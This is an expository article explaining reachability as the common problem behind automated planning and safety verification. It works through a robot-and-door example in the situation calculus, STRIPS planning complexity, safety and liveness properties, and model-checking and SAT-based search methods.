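# Reachability as a common formulation of planning and safety verification for autonomous agents

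## What it means for a situation to be reachable

The reachability problem is to decide whether a system can get from a given starting point to a state with a given property, using only steps from a fixed set. The system may be a robot, a program, a network protocol or a pair of aircraft. The problem arises mainly in automated planning, where the property is a goal and the aim is to find a sequence of actions that achieves it, and in formal verification, where the property is a hazard and the aim is to prove that no sequence of actions leads to it. The mathematical question is the same in both cases, so an algorithm that solves it can be used in both fields, and a proof that no such algorithm exists applies to both.

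### A robot, a door and a laboratory

Stating the reachability question exactly requires a language for describing actions. A common choice is the situation calculus, a logic for reasoning about change that goes back to John McCarthy's work in the 1960s. *Decidable Reasoning About Time in Finite-Domain Situation Calculus Theories* (Hofmann, Schupp and Lakemeyer, 2026) gives a compact version for worlds with finitely many objects.

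In this logic, a situation is a history of actions. The constant S0 stands for the initial situation, in which nothing has happened, and do(a, s) is the situation that results from doing action a in situation s. Opening a door and then crossing the threshold leads to do(cross, do(open, S0)), or [open; cross] for short. A fluent is a fact or quantity whose value can change from one situation to the next. It takes a situation as its last argument, so Open(s) means the door is open in s.

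Suppose a robot starts in a hall, next to a closed door with a laboratory behind it. The robot has three actions: open, close and cross. Two fluents are enough to describe its world, Open(s) for the door and InLab(s) for the robot's whereabouts. An action theory is a logical description of the initial situation, of when each action is possible, and of what each action changes. For this robot it comes to seven lines:

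```
¬Open(S0)
¬InLab(S0)

Poss(open, s)  ≡ ¬Open(s)
Poss(close, s) ≡ Open(s)
Poss(cross, s) ≡ Open(s)

Open(do(a, s))  ≡ a = open ∨ (Open(s) ∧ a ≠ close)
InLab(do(a, s)) ≡ (a = cross ∧ ¬InLab(s)) ∨ (InLab(s) ∧ a ≠ cross)
```

The last two lines are successor state axioms. Under the axiom for the door, the door is open after an action if and only if the action was to open it, or it was already open and the action was not to close it. The second condition keeps an open door open through actions that don't affect it. A full theory also includes axioms stating that different action names denote different actions, that there are no actions or objects beyond those listed, and that situations form a tree rooted at S0.

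A situation is identified by its history, unlike a state in the everyday sense. S0 and [open; close] are different situations, even though the robot is in the hall and the door is closed in both. The tree of situations is infinite, even though two yes-or-no fluents allow only four combinations of values.

The tree also contains histories that could never take place. For example, the logic allows the term do(cross, S0), in which the robot goes through a closed door, and the successor state axioms imply that the robot is in the laboratory afterwards. Such histories are excluded by requiring situations to be executable. A situation s is executable, written Exec(s), if every action in its history was possible when the robot took it. Formally, Exec(s) holds if Poss(a, s′) holds for every action a and situation s′ such that do(a, s′) is s or an earlier stage of s.

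Now the definition. Given an action theory D and a formula φ about the fluents in a single situation, φ is reachable if

D ⊨ ∃s (Exec(s) ∧ φ(s)).

The symbol ⊨ stands for entailment: in every world that fits the description D, there is an executable situation in which φ holds.

Let φ be the formula InLab(s) ∧ ¬Open(s), which describes a robot in the laboratory behind a closed door. φ is reachable by [open; cross; close]. Now suppose the builder fits an interlock, so that the robot can close the door only from the hall: Poss(close, s) ≡ Open(s) ∧ ¬InLab(s). Then φ is unreachable, because the robot can enter the laboratory only by crossing through an open door, and it cannot close the door once inside. The definition of reachability needs the condition Exec(s) because the impossible history [cross] satisfies φ in both theories. Without Exec, φ would count as reachable even with the interlock.

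### One formula, two readings

If an operator wants the robot to shut itself in the laboratory to take a measurement in the dark, φ is a goal. The witness s that makes the formula true is then a plan, because a situation is a history of actions and so lists the steps to carry out. A safety officer might instead want the robot never to be out of sight behind a closed door. In that case φ is a hazard, and the same witness, [open; cross; close], is a counterexample to the claim that the design is safe. With the interlock there is no witness, so the operator has to give up the measurement, but the safety officer has a proof that the design is safe.

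The operator and the safety officer use the same formula, but the operator needs a "yes" with a witness, meaning a history that reaches the situation, while the safety officer needs a "no". Exhibiting a single history can't establish a "no", because it has to hold for infinitely many of them.

A "yes" means that the robot can reach the situation, not that it will. The definition also treats all actions alike, as though one agent chose every one of them. This is useful for hazards, because an engineer can add the actions of passers-by or an intruder to the repertoire, and a "no" then covers any combination of these actions with the robot's own. It is a problem for goals, because a plan may depend on somebody else opening a door, which the robot cannot ensure. In both cases, the answer applies only to the world as the theory D describes it. If the real door can blow shut and D has no such action,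 a proof of safety may not hold for the real door.

### Plans out of proofs: Green's QA3

The idea that a proof of reachability contains a plan is as old as automated planning in logic. Green (1969), in *Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving*, described QA3, a program at the Stanford Research Institute that answered questions by proving theorems. QA3 used resolution, which proves a statement by adding its negation to the axioms and combining formulas until it reaches a contradiction.

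Green's introductory example has an object at position b in the initial state s1. By one axiom, if the object is at b in any state s, it is at c in the state push(object1, b, c, s). A second axiom describes pushing it from c to d in the same way. The question is whether there is a state in which the object is at d, written ∃s AT(object1, d, s).

QA3 starts from the negation: the object is at d in no state s. To this Green attached an extra piece, the "answer literal" ANSWER(s), which plays no part in the contradiction but shares the variable s with the rest. Combining the negated question with the axiom for the push from c to d leaves the object's being at c still to refute, and turns the answer into push(object1, c, d, s). Combining the result with the axiom for the push from b to c leaves the object's being at b, and the answer grows to push(object1, c, d, push(object1, b, c, s)). But the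 object is at b in s1, by the first axiom. There is the contradiction, with s1 in the place of s, and all that remains on the page is

ANSWER(push(object1, c, d, push(object1, b, c, s1))).

Reading this from the inside out gives the plan, which is to push the object from b to c and then from c to d. In this proof, QA3 filled in the last action first. The order depends on the proof strategy, but Green had shown in earlier work that the answers are correct under any strategy.

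These axioms do not include Exec. Green put each action's precondition into the "if" part of its effect axiom, so the prover could draw no conclusion from a push that could not happen. Later authors state preconditions separately from effects. Brachman and Levesque (2005) give the logic programming language Prolog a planning problem as a goal with two parts, that block b is on the floor in situation S and that S is legal. A situation is legal, which here means executable, if it is the initial one or results from a possible action in a legal one. Prolog returns the plan of picking the block up and dropping it, but Brachman and Levesque warn that planning problems are rarely this easy.

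Green had found that facts an action leaves unchanged need axioms too, and that to use such a fact five actions later, a prover must prove it again at every step. McCarthy called this the frame problem. Successor state axioms handle it by stating everything that can change a fluent in one equivalence. The choice of axioms also greatly affected the search. On the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with three discs, a good set of 13 axioms let QA3 find the seven-move solution after generating 98 clauses and keeping 25, but many other axiomatizations led to no solution. One problem was that QA3 typically searched backward from the goal, so it could come upon arrangements with a large disc on a small one. The goal would follow from these arrangements, but no legal play from the start produces them. Green added a predicate for legal stacks to keep the search away from them.

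One of Green's examples shows that proving a goal reachable does not always give a robot a plan it can execute. Action i leads from a to either b or c, but it is not known which. Action j leads from b to the goal d, and action k leads from c to d. QA3 can prove that a state with the robot at d exists, but its answer is "i then j, or i then k", which does not specify which action to take after i. Green added axioms for tests and conditional actions, which allowed QA3 to produce a usable program: do i, then do j if at b and k otherwise. The definition of reachability above avoids this problem only because Hofmann and colleagues assume complete information about the initial situation and each action has one definite outcome. Every fluent therefore has a definite value after every history, and if φ is reachable, some particular history reaches it. Without complete information, φ can be neither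 provably reachable nor provably unreachable, which matters when φ represents a hazard.

### Which requirements fit the formula

Goals are easy to describe as situations to reach, but hazards need more care because people state safety requirements in many ways, not all of which concern a single situation.

The vocabulary comes from the verification of programs in which several processes run at once. *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) distinguishes safety properties, which require that something not happen, from liveness properties, which require that something happen. Its first example is a producer that puts messages into a buffer with room for b messages and a consumer that takes them out. If n is the number of messages in the buffer, the requirement is that 0 ≤ n ≤ b throughout every execution.

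Such a requirement is an invariant, which is a formula that is true in every state of every possible execution. A formula ψ is an invariant exactly if ¬ψ is unreachable, so the engineer takes ¬ψ as the hazard, here n < 0 or n > b, and checks that it is unreachable.

Other safety properties concern the history. Suppose the laboratory is contaminated, and the robot must never come back to the hall once it has been inside. No formula over Open and InLab expresses a violation. After [open] and after [open; cross; cross] the robot is in the hall and the door is open, and only the second history is a violation. The remedy is a monitor, an extra fluent that remembers what the requirement needs:

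Visited(do(a, s)) ≡ Visited(s) ∨ (a = cross ∧ ¬InLab(s)), with ¬Visited(S0).

The hazard becomes Visited(s) ∧ ¬InLab(s), a formula about one situation. No precondition mentions Visited, so the monitor only records and doesn't affect what the robot can do.

Extra variables can turn any safety property into an invariant, though they can take a lot of memory. In *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (2024), Lamport recalls that the 1977 paper already asserted this, and that it became obvious once safety had a rigorous definition. Alpern and Schneider (1985) give such a definition in *Defining Liveness*. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of executions. A property P is a safety property if every execution outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P. The violation, or "bad thing", therefore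 happens at an identifiable point, and a monitor only has to detect that point. In *Recognizing Safety and Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1986) build such monitors as automata that read an execution state by state and have no transition left when the bad thing happens.

The monitor needs only finite memory if a finite automaton can recognize the bad histories. Checking the requirement then reduces to reachability in the product of the system and the automaton, a combined system that moves both at once. Kfoury states this result in course slides on *regular safety properties* and adds that some safety properties have bad histories that no finite automaton can recognize. "The robot never hands out more cups than it has collected" is an example if there is no limit on the cups. Its monitor has to count them, which requires a fluent that can hold any number, and that is a serious addition to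 an action theory.

Alpern and Schneider define a liveness property as one that every finite sequence of states can be extended to satisfy. One of their examples is starvation freedom, the requirement that a process makes progress infinitely often. For the robot without an interlock, "it returns to the hall again and again" is also a liveness property, because whatever the robot has done so far, it can still open the door if necessary, cross, and keep coming back. A counterexample must therefore be an infinite history, such as entering the laboratory and then opening and closing the door forever, rather than a single situation. Lamport (2019), in *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness*, explains that one can show a safety violation by pointing to a place in the execution, but must view the whole execution to know that it violates "x eventually equals 3".

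The formula ∃s (Exec(s) ∧ φ(s)) ranges over finite histories, so it cannot express liveness, the requirement that something good eventually happens. To express liveness in the situation calculus, logicians add infinite paths. *Infinite Paths in the Situation Calculus*, for example, considers infinite sequences of situations in which each comes from the last by an executable action. In a system with finitely many states, a liveness violation appears as a loop, so a checker can search for a reachable state and then for a path from that state back to itself that avoids the good thing. This nests one reachability search inside another, which takes more computation. Adding a deadline turns the requirement into a safety property. For example, "the robot is back in the hall within ten actions of entering the laboratory" is a safety property because ten actions are enough to violate it.

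Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so every requirement has a part that a reachability check can settle and a remainder that needs other methods. For "the robot stays in the hall until the bell rings, and the bell does ring", the check settles whether the robot can leave too early, but other methods are needed to determine whether the bell rings. To prove the result for a property P, let C be the smallest safety property that contains P, and let L contain every execution except those in C but not in P. The executions in both C and L are then exactly those in P. If L were not a liveness property, some finite sequence would have no continuation in L, so all of its continuations would lie in C but outside P. Removing them from C would leave a smaller safety property that still contains P, which contradicts the choice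 of C.

### What a method has to satisfy

A method for the reachability problem takes a theory D and a formula φ, and either returns "reachable" or "unreachable" or runs forever. Hofmann and colleagues ask for a method that is sound, complete, and terminating. A sound method returns "reachable" only when φ is reachable, a complete method returns "reachable" whenever φ is reachable, and a terminating method returns an answer on every input.

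It is easy to build a method that has any two of soundness, completeness and termination but lacks the third. A search through all histories of at most ten actions is sound and always stops, but it misses every plan of eleven. A program that prints "reachable" for every input is complete and terminates, but it is not sound. A search through all histories with no limit on their length can be sound and complete, but it never ends when φ is unreachable. A method with all three properties always answers correctly. If φ is reachable, completeness ensures that the method reports "reachable". If φ is unreachable, termination guarantees an answer and soundness rules out "reachable", so the method must report "unreachable".

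A wrong answer costs the planner and the verifier different things.

| Verdict | Truth | If φ is a goal | If φ is a hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reachable" | reachable | a working plan | a real counterexample |
| "reachable" | unreachable | a broken plan | a false alarm |
| "unreachable" | reachable | a missed plan | a missed hazard |
| "unreachable" | unreachable | a goal rightly given up | a proof of safety |

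A false "reachable" is also easier to notice than a false "unreachable". If a method reports "reachable" and supplies a plan as a witness, a small separate program can replay the actions in the model and check whether each was possible and whether φ holds at the end, but a false "unreachable" comes with no plan to replay.

No method can correctly decide reachability for every program in finite time. The university course slides *Program Analysis* derive this from the halting problem, the problem of telling whether a given program ever stops. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program divides by zero. Take any program p that does no division, and write a new program that runs p and then computes 5/0. The new program reaches the division exactly if p stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. The slides conclude from Rice's theorem of 1953 that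 interesting analyses must have false positives, false negatives or runs that do not end.

### Erring on the right side

Let R be the set of reachable states and B the set of states in which φ holds. The task is to determine whether R and B overlap. R is often too large or too irregular to compute, so the method computes another set instead. Some error is often unavoidable, and the kind of error matters.

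An over-approximation O contains every reachable state and perhaps some unreachable ones. If O and B do not overlap, a verifier can conclude that no state in B is reachable, because the reachable set R lies inside O. If they do overlap, the states they share may be unreachable, so the alarm may be false. An under-approximation U contains only reachable states, but perhaps not all of them. If U and B overlap, the states they share are reachable, so a plan exists. If they do not, a plan may still exist outside U.

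In the robot example, a search to depth two finds three of the four combinations of fluents. It misses the one in which the robot is in the laboratory behind a closed door, because reaching it takes three actions. This search under-approximates the reachable situations, so anyone who took it for a proof of safety would miss the hazard. An analysis that ignores preconditions to save effort over-approximates them. For the robot with the interlock, it admits all four combinations and raises a false alarm because it lets the robot walk through a closed door.

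So over-approximation serves safety and under-approximation serves planning. Under-approximation also suits bug finding, which likewise needs witnesses that exist. *On Algebra of Program Correctness and Incorrectness* describes the same trade-off in program analysis: over-approximation misses no bugs but can report false ones, while under-approximation, which is what testing amounts to, can miss bugs but reports no false ones. O'Hearn (2020) quotes Edsger Dijkstra's remark about this limit of under-approximation, that testing can show the presence of bugs but is hopeless for showing their absence. O'Hearn developed incorrectness logic for bug finding, to describe erroneous states that actual executions can reach. In *On Extending Incorrectness Logic with Backwards Reasoning*, Verbeek, Sefat and colleagues (2025) note that a tool built on such a logic reports only reachable bugs.

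The meanings of "sound" and "complete" depend on what an analysis is meant to establish. In much of the verification literature, a tool is sound if its "safe" verdicts can be trusted. The course slides *Program Analysis* define a sound analysis as one that finds all bugs of a given kind, and a complete one as one that reports only real bugs. When the claim is that a hazard is reachable, the terms swap, so a sound analysis reports only reachable hazards and a complete one finds all of them. Both usages are correct because, as Smaragdakis explains in the lecture *From Soundiness to Soundness*, an analysis is sound if its claims are true, and the meaning therefore depends on what one takes the claim to be. A sound verifier is also a complete bug finder, since a verifier is used to claim that errors are absent and a bug detector that they are present.

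A tool described as sound may be sound for only part of the programming language. Smaragdakis maintains that no practical over-approximating whole-program analysis is sound in the verifier's sense. The soundness proofs are correct, but they cover a restricted language, while real programs load code at run time and call procedures by names that they compute. *In Defense of Soundiness*, a manifesto on the same subject, finds such gaps everywhere in practical tools and complains that most researchers outside a small group of experts are unaware of them. Smaragdakis's alternative is an analysis that gives a result only where it can guarantee one, which it did for about 40% of the variables in realistic programs.

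### Regression, and a search that may not end

The standard technique for checking a single history is regression, which repeatedly turns a question about a later situation into an equivalent question about an earlier one, until the question is only about S0.

Take [open; cross; close] and φ = InLab ∧ ¬Open in the version without the interlock. After close, the door is certainly not open, according to the successor state axiom for Open, so the second half of φ is true and drops out. Closing the door does not move the robot, so InLab holds after close exactly if it held before. Before that came cross, after which the robot is in the laboratory exactly if it was not there earlier. Before that came open, which does not move the robot either. What remains of φ is ¬InLab(S0). The preconditions reduce in the same way. The door must be closed for open to be possible, which gives ¬Open(S0), and the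 preconditions of cross and close come out true because the door is open by then. The whole question, whether this history is executable and ends in φ, has become

¬InLab(S0) ∧ ¬Open(S0),

and both parts are among the axioms. Successor state axioms are equivalences, so no step gains or loses anything. Green's prover did something similar when it worked back from d to c to b, except that it had to find the actions along the way.

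Regression checks a single given history. To search for a reachable situation, one can list all histories in order of length, starting with the empty one, and check each in turn. The robot has three actions, so there are 13 histories of fewer than three actions and 27 of exactly three, and the plan is among these 40 candidates. With ten actions and a shortest plan of twenty steps, there are 10^20 candidates of that length alone, so planners avoid this method when they have an alternative. The procedure requires that the possible actions can be listed and that every check terminates. Under these conditions, it is sound and complete, so it finds a witness whenever one exists. This makes reachability semi-decidable, which means that an algorithm confirms every "yes" but may run forever when the answer is "no".

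This guarantee is respectable for a planner, though slow, but it is almost useless for a safety verifier. If the interlock is restored and the search starts with the robot behind a closed door, the procedure checks [open], then [open; close] and [open; cross], then [open; close; open], and so on indefinitely, although no new combination of fluents appears after the first two actions. The procedure never has grounds for stopping because it treats every history as new. An hour without a counterexample is no evidence of safety, since the next candidate may be one.

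Enumeration cannot show that a situation is unreachable. That requires noticing that different histories lead to the same state, or finding an inductive invariant, a formula that holds at the start and that no action can break. No fixed method can confirm the safety of every safe system in a class of action theories where candidates can be listed and checked but reachability is undecidable. If one could, alternating its steps with those of the enumeration would decide reachability, because one of the two would always stop.

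## A robot in a finite world

In a world with a fixed number of true-or-false facts, a state is an assignment of true or false to every fact, so there are finitely many states. The current state determines which actions are possible and what each action changes. Two histories that end in the same state therefore have the same possible continuations, and a search needs to follow only one of them. Given enough time and memory, a search through the states can answer every reachability question.

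### Actions as lists

The usual notation for such worlds comes from STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, presented it as a remedy for two weaknesses of Green's system. Green's prover used a single search both to choose actions and to work out what was true after them, which they thought grossly inefficient, and it suffered from the frame problem. STRIPS kept the prover QA3, but only for questions about one state at a time, such as whether an action is possible there. A separate mechanism computed the next state by removing the formulas on the action's delete list, adding those on its add list, and leaving the rest unchanged.

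The original program described states in first-order logic. In *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, Bylander (1994) studied a version with only plain facts. A problem consists of a finite set of facts, a finite set of actions, an initial state and a goal, which lists facts that must be true and facts that must be false. Each action has preconditions of the same form as the goal, an add list of facts and a delete list of facts. If the set S of currently true facts satisfies the preconditions, the action leads to (S ∪ add list) \ delete list.

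Suppose the laboratory robot has to fetch a sample and needs a gripper that hangs in the hall. Four facts describe its world: Open (the door is open), InLab (the robot is in the laboratory), Gripper (it has fitted the gripper) and Sample (it holds the sample). All four are false at the start.

| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| open | not Open | Open | |
| close | Open, not InLab | | Open |
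| enter | Open, not InLab | InLab | |
| leave | Open, InLab | | InLab |
| fit | not InLab, not Gripper | Gripper | |
| take | InLab, Gripper, not Sample | Sample | |

The effects of a STRIPS action do not depend on the state, so the earlier action "cross" has become two actions, "enter" and "leave". The precondition "not InLab" on "close" is the interlock.

### The reachable states, layer by layer

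Layer 0 contains only the initial state. Each later layer contains the states that one action can produce from the previous layer and that have not appeared in any earlier layer. From the initial state, the robot can open the door or fit the gripper, which gives {Open} and {Gripper}. From {Open}, closing the door leads back to the initial state, entering gives {Open, InLab}, and fitting the gripper gives {Open, Gripper}. From {Gripper}, the only possible action is to open the door, which gives {Open, Gripper} again. The histories [open; fit] and [fit; open] lead to the same state, so the search continues from it only once.

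| Layer | New states |
|---|---|
| 0 | {} |
| 1 | {Open}, {Gripper} |
| 2 | {Open, InLab}, {Open, Gripper} |
| 3 | {Open, InLab, Gripper} |
| 4 | {Open, InLab, Gripper, Sample} |
| 5 | {Open, Gripper, Sample} |
| 6 | {Gripper, Sample} |
| 7 | none |

Suppose the goal is for the robot to be back in the hall with the sample and the door closed, written Sample ∧ ¬InLab ∧ ¬Open. The state in layer 6 satisfies this goal. If the search records which action first produced each state, tracing these records back gives a plan, such as [fit; open; enter; take; leave; close]. No shorter plan exists, because a shorter one would have put a goal state in an earlier layer.

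The hazard is again a robot in the laboratory behind a closed door, InLab ∧ ¬Open. The robot is in the laboratory in three of the nine reachable states, and the door is open in all three, so the hazard is unreachable. A planner could have stopped at layer 6, but the safety verdict depends on the empty layer 7, which shows that the table contains every reachable state. Without the interlock, the hazardous state {InLab} would appear in layer 3.

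### Why the search ends, and what it can cost

With n facts there are at most 2^n states. Every layer before the empty one adds at least one new state, so the search must end, and reachability is decidable. The number of states also limits the length of a shortest plan. A plan of 2^n actions passes through 2^n + 1 states, counting the first, so it visits some state twice. Removing the actions between the two visits leaves a shorter plan. A shortest plan therefore has at most 2^n − 1 actions. For the robot this limit is 15 actions, although every reachable state is at most six actions away.

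The limit on the number of states grows much faster than the description of the problem. Bylander's encoding of a table with b blocks, where an arm can move one block at a time, uses b² + b facts and b³ − b² actions. Ten blocks therefore require 110 facts and 900 actions, and the facts have 2^110, or about 10^33, possible combinations. Only some 59 million of these are real arrangements of blocks, but each additional block multiplies that number too.

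Bylander proved that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the size of the input, however long it takes. A problem is PSPACE-complete if it is in this class and every other problem in the class can be translated into it quickly.

The layered search may have to store exponentially many states, so it doesn't show that planning is in PSPACE. Bylander's proof uses a method that stores very few. To check whether at most N actions lead from state A to state B, it tries every possible state M and checks whether at most N/2 actions lead from A to M, and at most N/2 from M to B. It splits these checks the same way until N is 1, when it only has to try each action once. Starting from N = 2^n, this takes n halvings, so the method stores only about n states at a time. It is too slow to use in practice. With 20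 facts, layered search stores at most about a million states, while the halving method stores about twenty but may have to make 2^420 checks.

For the other half of the proof, Bylander turned computations into planning problems. A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer. Its head stands on one cell of a tape, and in each step it reads a symbol, writes a symbol, moves to a neighbouring cell and changes its internal state. Let the fact in(i, x) mean that cell i holds symbol x, and at(i, q) that the head is on cell i in internal state q. If the machine reads x in state q, and its program tells it to write y, move right and go into state q′, three actions imitate the step:

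```
at(i,q), in(i,x)     →  add do(i,q,x)    delete at(i,q)
do(i,q,x), in(i,x)   →  add in(i,y)      delete in(i,x)
do(i,q,x), in(i,y)   →  add at(i+1,q′)   delete do(i,q,x)
```

The fact do(i, q, x) marks a step in progress, so the three actions can only happen in this order. One more kind of action adds the fact "accept" when the machine stops with the answer "yes". A plan for "accept" then exists exactly if the machine accepts its input. The number of actions is proportional to the number of rules in the machine's program times the number of cells, so the translation is short whenever the memory is polynomial. A fast planning algorithm would therefore solve every problem in PSPACE quickly, which computer scientists generally assume is impossible. Verification is just as hard, because "accept" can be treated as a hazard instead of a goal.

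None of these actions has more than two preconditions or more than two effects, each has only one possible outcome, and the initial state is fully known. Bylander found easier cases only under severe restrictions. If no action deletes anything, true facts accumulate, so a shortest plan has no more actions than there are facts, and the problem is only NP-complete. If every action has a single effect and only positive preconditions, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, because a plan can first make facts true and then make others false.

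Even the shortest plan can be exponentially long. In the Tower of Hanoi with n discs and three pegs, 3n facts record which disc is on which peg, and 6n actions move a disc from one peg to another if no smaller disc is on either. When the largest disc moves, all the others must be on the third peg. The n − 1 smaller discs must therefore all move from one peg to another before the largest disc's first move and again after its last, so the length h(n) of the shortest plan satisfies h(n) = 2h(n − 1) + 1, which gives h(n) = 2^n − 1. Three discs take the seven moves that Green's program found. With 64 discs, the problem has 192 facts and 384 actions, and its shortest plan has about 1.8 × 10^19 steps.

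Still, anyone who knows the puzzle can tell at once that a plan exists. In *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁*, Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) point out that exponentially long plans do not prove the yes-or-no question hard, since a "yes" may have other short evidence. They study the case where each action has at most one precondition and one effect. This case is NP-hard, but as of February 2026 nobody had shown whether it is also in NP or PSPACE-hard. Using a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a true-or-false formula true, they proved that a shortest plan in this class has at most 29 actions for five facts and at most 39 for six, compared with general limits of 31 and 63. The computation for six facts took about two weeks on one processor core.

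### Model checkers as planners, and planners as model checkers

A model checker takes a description of a system and a property, and either confirms that every execution has the property or returns an execution that doesn't. To make it find a plan, one tells it that the goal never holds. Magnago, in *nuXmv for planning*, teaches this trick for the model checker nuXmv. For the robot, the claim would be

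G ¬(Sample ∧ ¬InLab ∧ ¬Open),

where G means "at every point of every execution". The claim is false, and the counterexample is a sequence of states that ends with the sample in the hall. The actions between these states are the plan.

One of Magnago's examples combines a goal and a hazard in the same query. A ferryman has to take a wolf, a sheep and a cabbage across a river without leaving the sheep alone with either of the others. Magnago gives the checker the claim that no execution stays safe until it reaches the far bank, and the checker's counterexample is a safe crossing. Magnago also warns that it is easy to mistranslate a rule. In the blocks example, someone might write the rule that a covered block cannot move as "if a block is clear, it is the one that moves". Whenever two blocks are clear, this condition contradicts itself and the model has no next step. This mistake is dangerous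 when the query is a hazard, because a model that is stuck never reaches the hazard.

A planner can also check safety. If it is given a hazard as its goal, any plan it finds is a counterexample to safety. *The Deterministic Part of IPC-4* (2011) describes how the organizers of the 2004 international planning competition used Stefan Edelkamp's automatic translation from Promela, the input language of the model checker SPIN, into PDDL, the standard input language of planners. The entrants then searched two simple communication protocols for errors without changing their programs. *Engineering Benchmarks for Planning* (2011) reports that state-of-the-art planners were often faster than model checkers on verification problems translated this way.

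In *A Comparison of Unsolvability Certificates in Planning and Model Checking*, Helmert and Schindler (2026) work out the correspondence for hardware. They translate a planning task into a circuit with one memory bit for each fact and one input for each action. The bit for a fact v is on in the next step if the selected action adds v, or if v is on now and the selected action does not delete it. This is a successor state axiom built out of logic gates, and each planning step becomes one step of the circuit. A translation from circuits to planning cannot match steps one to one without growing exponentially, on the usual assumption that NP-complete problems have no fast algorithm. A circuit with 50 inputs has 2^50 possible choices in each step, while a planner chooses from a list of actions. Deciding whether a circuit can become unsafe in a single step is already NP-complete, but a planner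 can answer the same question about a planning task by trying each action once. To avoid exponential growth, the translation therefore has to use several actions to imitate one step of the circuit.

That the translation exists does not mean it is efficient. Berardi and De Giacomo, in *Planning Via Model Checking*, tested this after the planning competition of 2000. They ran the model checkers SPIN and SMV against three planners: IPP, one of the best in the 1998 competition, FF, one of the best in 2000, and TLPLAN. There were six kinds of problem, and each program had 30 minutes per instance on a 1,000 MHz Pentium III with 512 MB of memory. These are the largest instances that four of the programs solved on three of the problems:

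| Problem | IPP | FF | SMV | SPIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elevator (passengers) | 9 | all tried | 19 | 7 |
| Two-handed robot moving balls | 12 | 250 or more | 22 | 10 |
| Machine scheduling (parts) | 7 | 51 | 4 | none |

With 22 balls, SMV took 1,528 seconds and FF took 0.05. SPIN searches depth first, following one history as far as it will go, and for eight balls it returned a plan of 7,489 actions when 23 are enough. SMV searches breadth first, in layers, and found a 23-action plan. SPIN's performance depended heavily on how the problem was encoded. With a special encoding that used its built-in communication channels, it solved the problem for 250 balls in under eight seconds. Berardi and De Giacomo concluded that the model checkers performed about as well as IPP and that FF performed far better than either.

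FF's advantage came from estimating the distance to the goal by solving a simplified problem in which actions delete nothing. Faster computers have not closed the gap. *Planner Museum* (Lequen, Joergensen and colleagues, 2026) reran 29 planners from the competitions of 1998 to 2023 on modern machines, using 42 kinds of problem and again allowing 30 minutes per task. IPP solved 40 tasks and FF solved 537. MIPS, a planner from 2000 built on model-checking techniques, solved 67, and the SAT-based planner Madagascar from 2014 solved 380. The best planner, Levitron from 2023, solved 953.

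Planners that estimate distances do better in these results, but the tasks come from planning competitions, and the order changes on other problems. In *A Good Snowman is Hard to Plan* (2023), fairly simple SAT encodings of a puzzle game beat state-of-the-art planners by a wide margin. On 522 instances of another puzzle, *Challenges in Modelling and Solving Plotting with PDDL* (2023) found that the planner Fast Downward ran out of memory on 249 and out of time on 195, always while listing the concrete actions, before search began. Results from verification don't always carry over to planning either. *Everything You Always Wanted to Know About Generalization of Proof Obligations* (2021) ran PDR, a leading hardware-checking algorithm, on 1,641 planning tasks and found that the more computationally demanding variants of one of its steps were much more competitive there than on circuits. There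 is less evidence on problems with no solution, though *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025) has compared planners and model checkers on unsolvable timed tasks. Neither kind of tool is best overall, so someone with a particular model to check would do well to try both.

### Searching whole sets of states

SMV was one of the first programs to search symbolically, which means that it handled sets of states as formulas instead of storing the states one by one. The nine reachable states of the robot are exactly those that satisfy

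(InLab → Open) ∧ (Sample → Gripper).

Twenty such independent pairs of facts would have 3^20 reachable states, about 3.5 billion, but the formula would be only twenty times as long as the formula for one pair.

Speck and Helmert (2025), in *On Performance Guarantees for Symbolic Search in Classical Planning*, describe how the search proceeds. It represents formulas as binary decision diagrams, which are graphs that test one fact after another and share identical parts. The robot's nine states need four test nodes. A further formula, the transition relation T(x, x′), holds if some action leads from state x to state x′. If L is the formula for the current layer, the successors are the states x′ that satisfy

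∃x (L(x) ∧ T(x, x′)).

One such computation, the image operation, replaces all the individual steps from a layer. The search then removes the states it has already seen and checks whether any of the rest are goal states. If no new states remain, the goal is unreachable. Since the search does not record where each state came from, it recovers a plan by working backwards from the goal state through the stored layers.

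Symbolic search fails when the diagrams become too large. Their size can depend exponentially on the order in which they test the facts, and some formulas have large diagrams in every order. In the 2023 competition, no symbolic planner solved a single Rubik's Cube task, although some needed only a few actions and ordinary blind search solved those easily. The planners failed because they built one diagram for everything a twist of the cube changes. Speck and Helmert split it into several smaller diagrams, which let their planner solve such tasks. This technique had long been standard in model checking but not in planning.

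### Bounded search, and when finding nothing is a proof

Another approach is to fix the number of actions in advance and leave the search to a SAT solver. Let I(x) be a formula for the initial state and φ the goal or the hazard. For a bound k, the solver receives

I(x₀) ∧ T(x₀, x₁) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ∧ φ(xₖ),

with a separate copy of every fact for each point in time. Any values that make the formula true describe a history of k actions that ends in φ. Planners have used this method since Kautz and Selman introduced planning as satisfiability in 1992, and in verification it goes by the name of bounded model checking. For the robot's goal, the formula has no solution for k = 0 to 5. With k = 6 it has 28 variables for facts and 36 for actions, and its solutions are the shortest plans.

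For the hazard, the solver returns "no solution" at every bound, and each result covers only histories of that length. Together, the results for k = 0 to 6 prove the robot safe, because every reachable state lies within six actions of the start. But the six-action limit comes from the table of layers, which the solver never computed. The number of facts alone guarantees only that 15 actions are enough. A bound that is enough for a proof is called a completeness threshold. For 100 facts, the general threshold of 2^100 − 1 is useless, because the formula would need that many copies of the transition relation.

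Engineers can often find a smaller threshold by having the solver search for a history of k actions in which no state occurs twice. If none exists, every reachable state is fewer than k actions away, since a shortest history never repeats a state. The robot has no such history of seven actions, so searching up to six actions is enough for a proof. The threshold found this way can be far larger than necessary. If a robot can switch 20 lamps on and off in any order, every state is within 20 actions of the start, but the robot can go through all the combinations without repeating one, which takes 1,048,575 actions.

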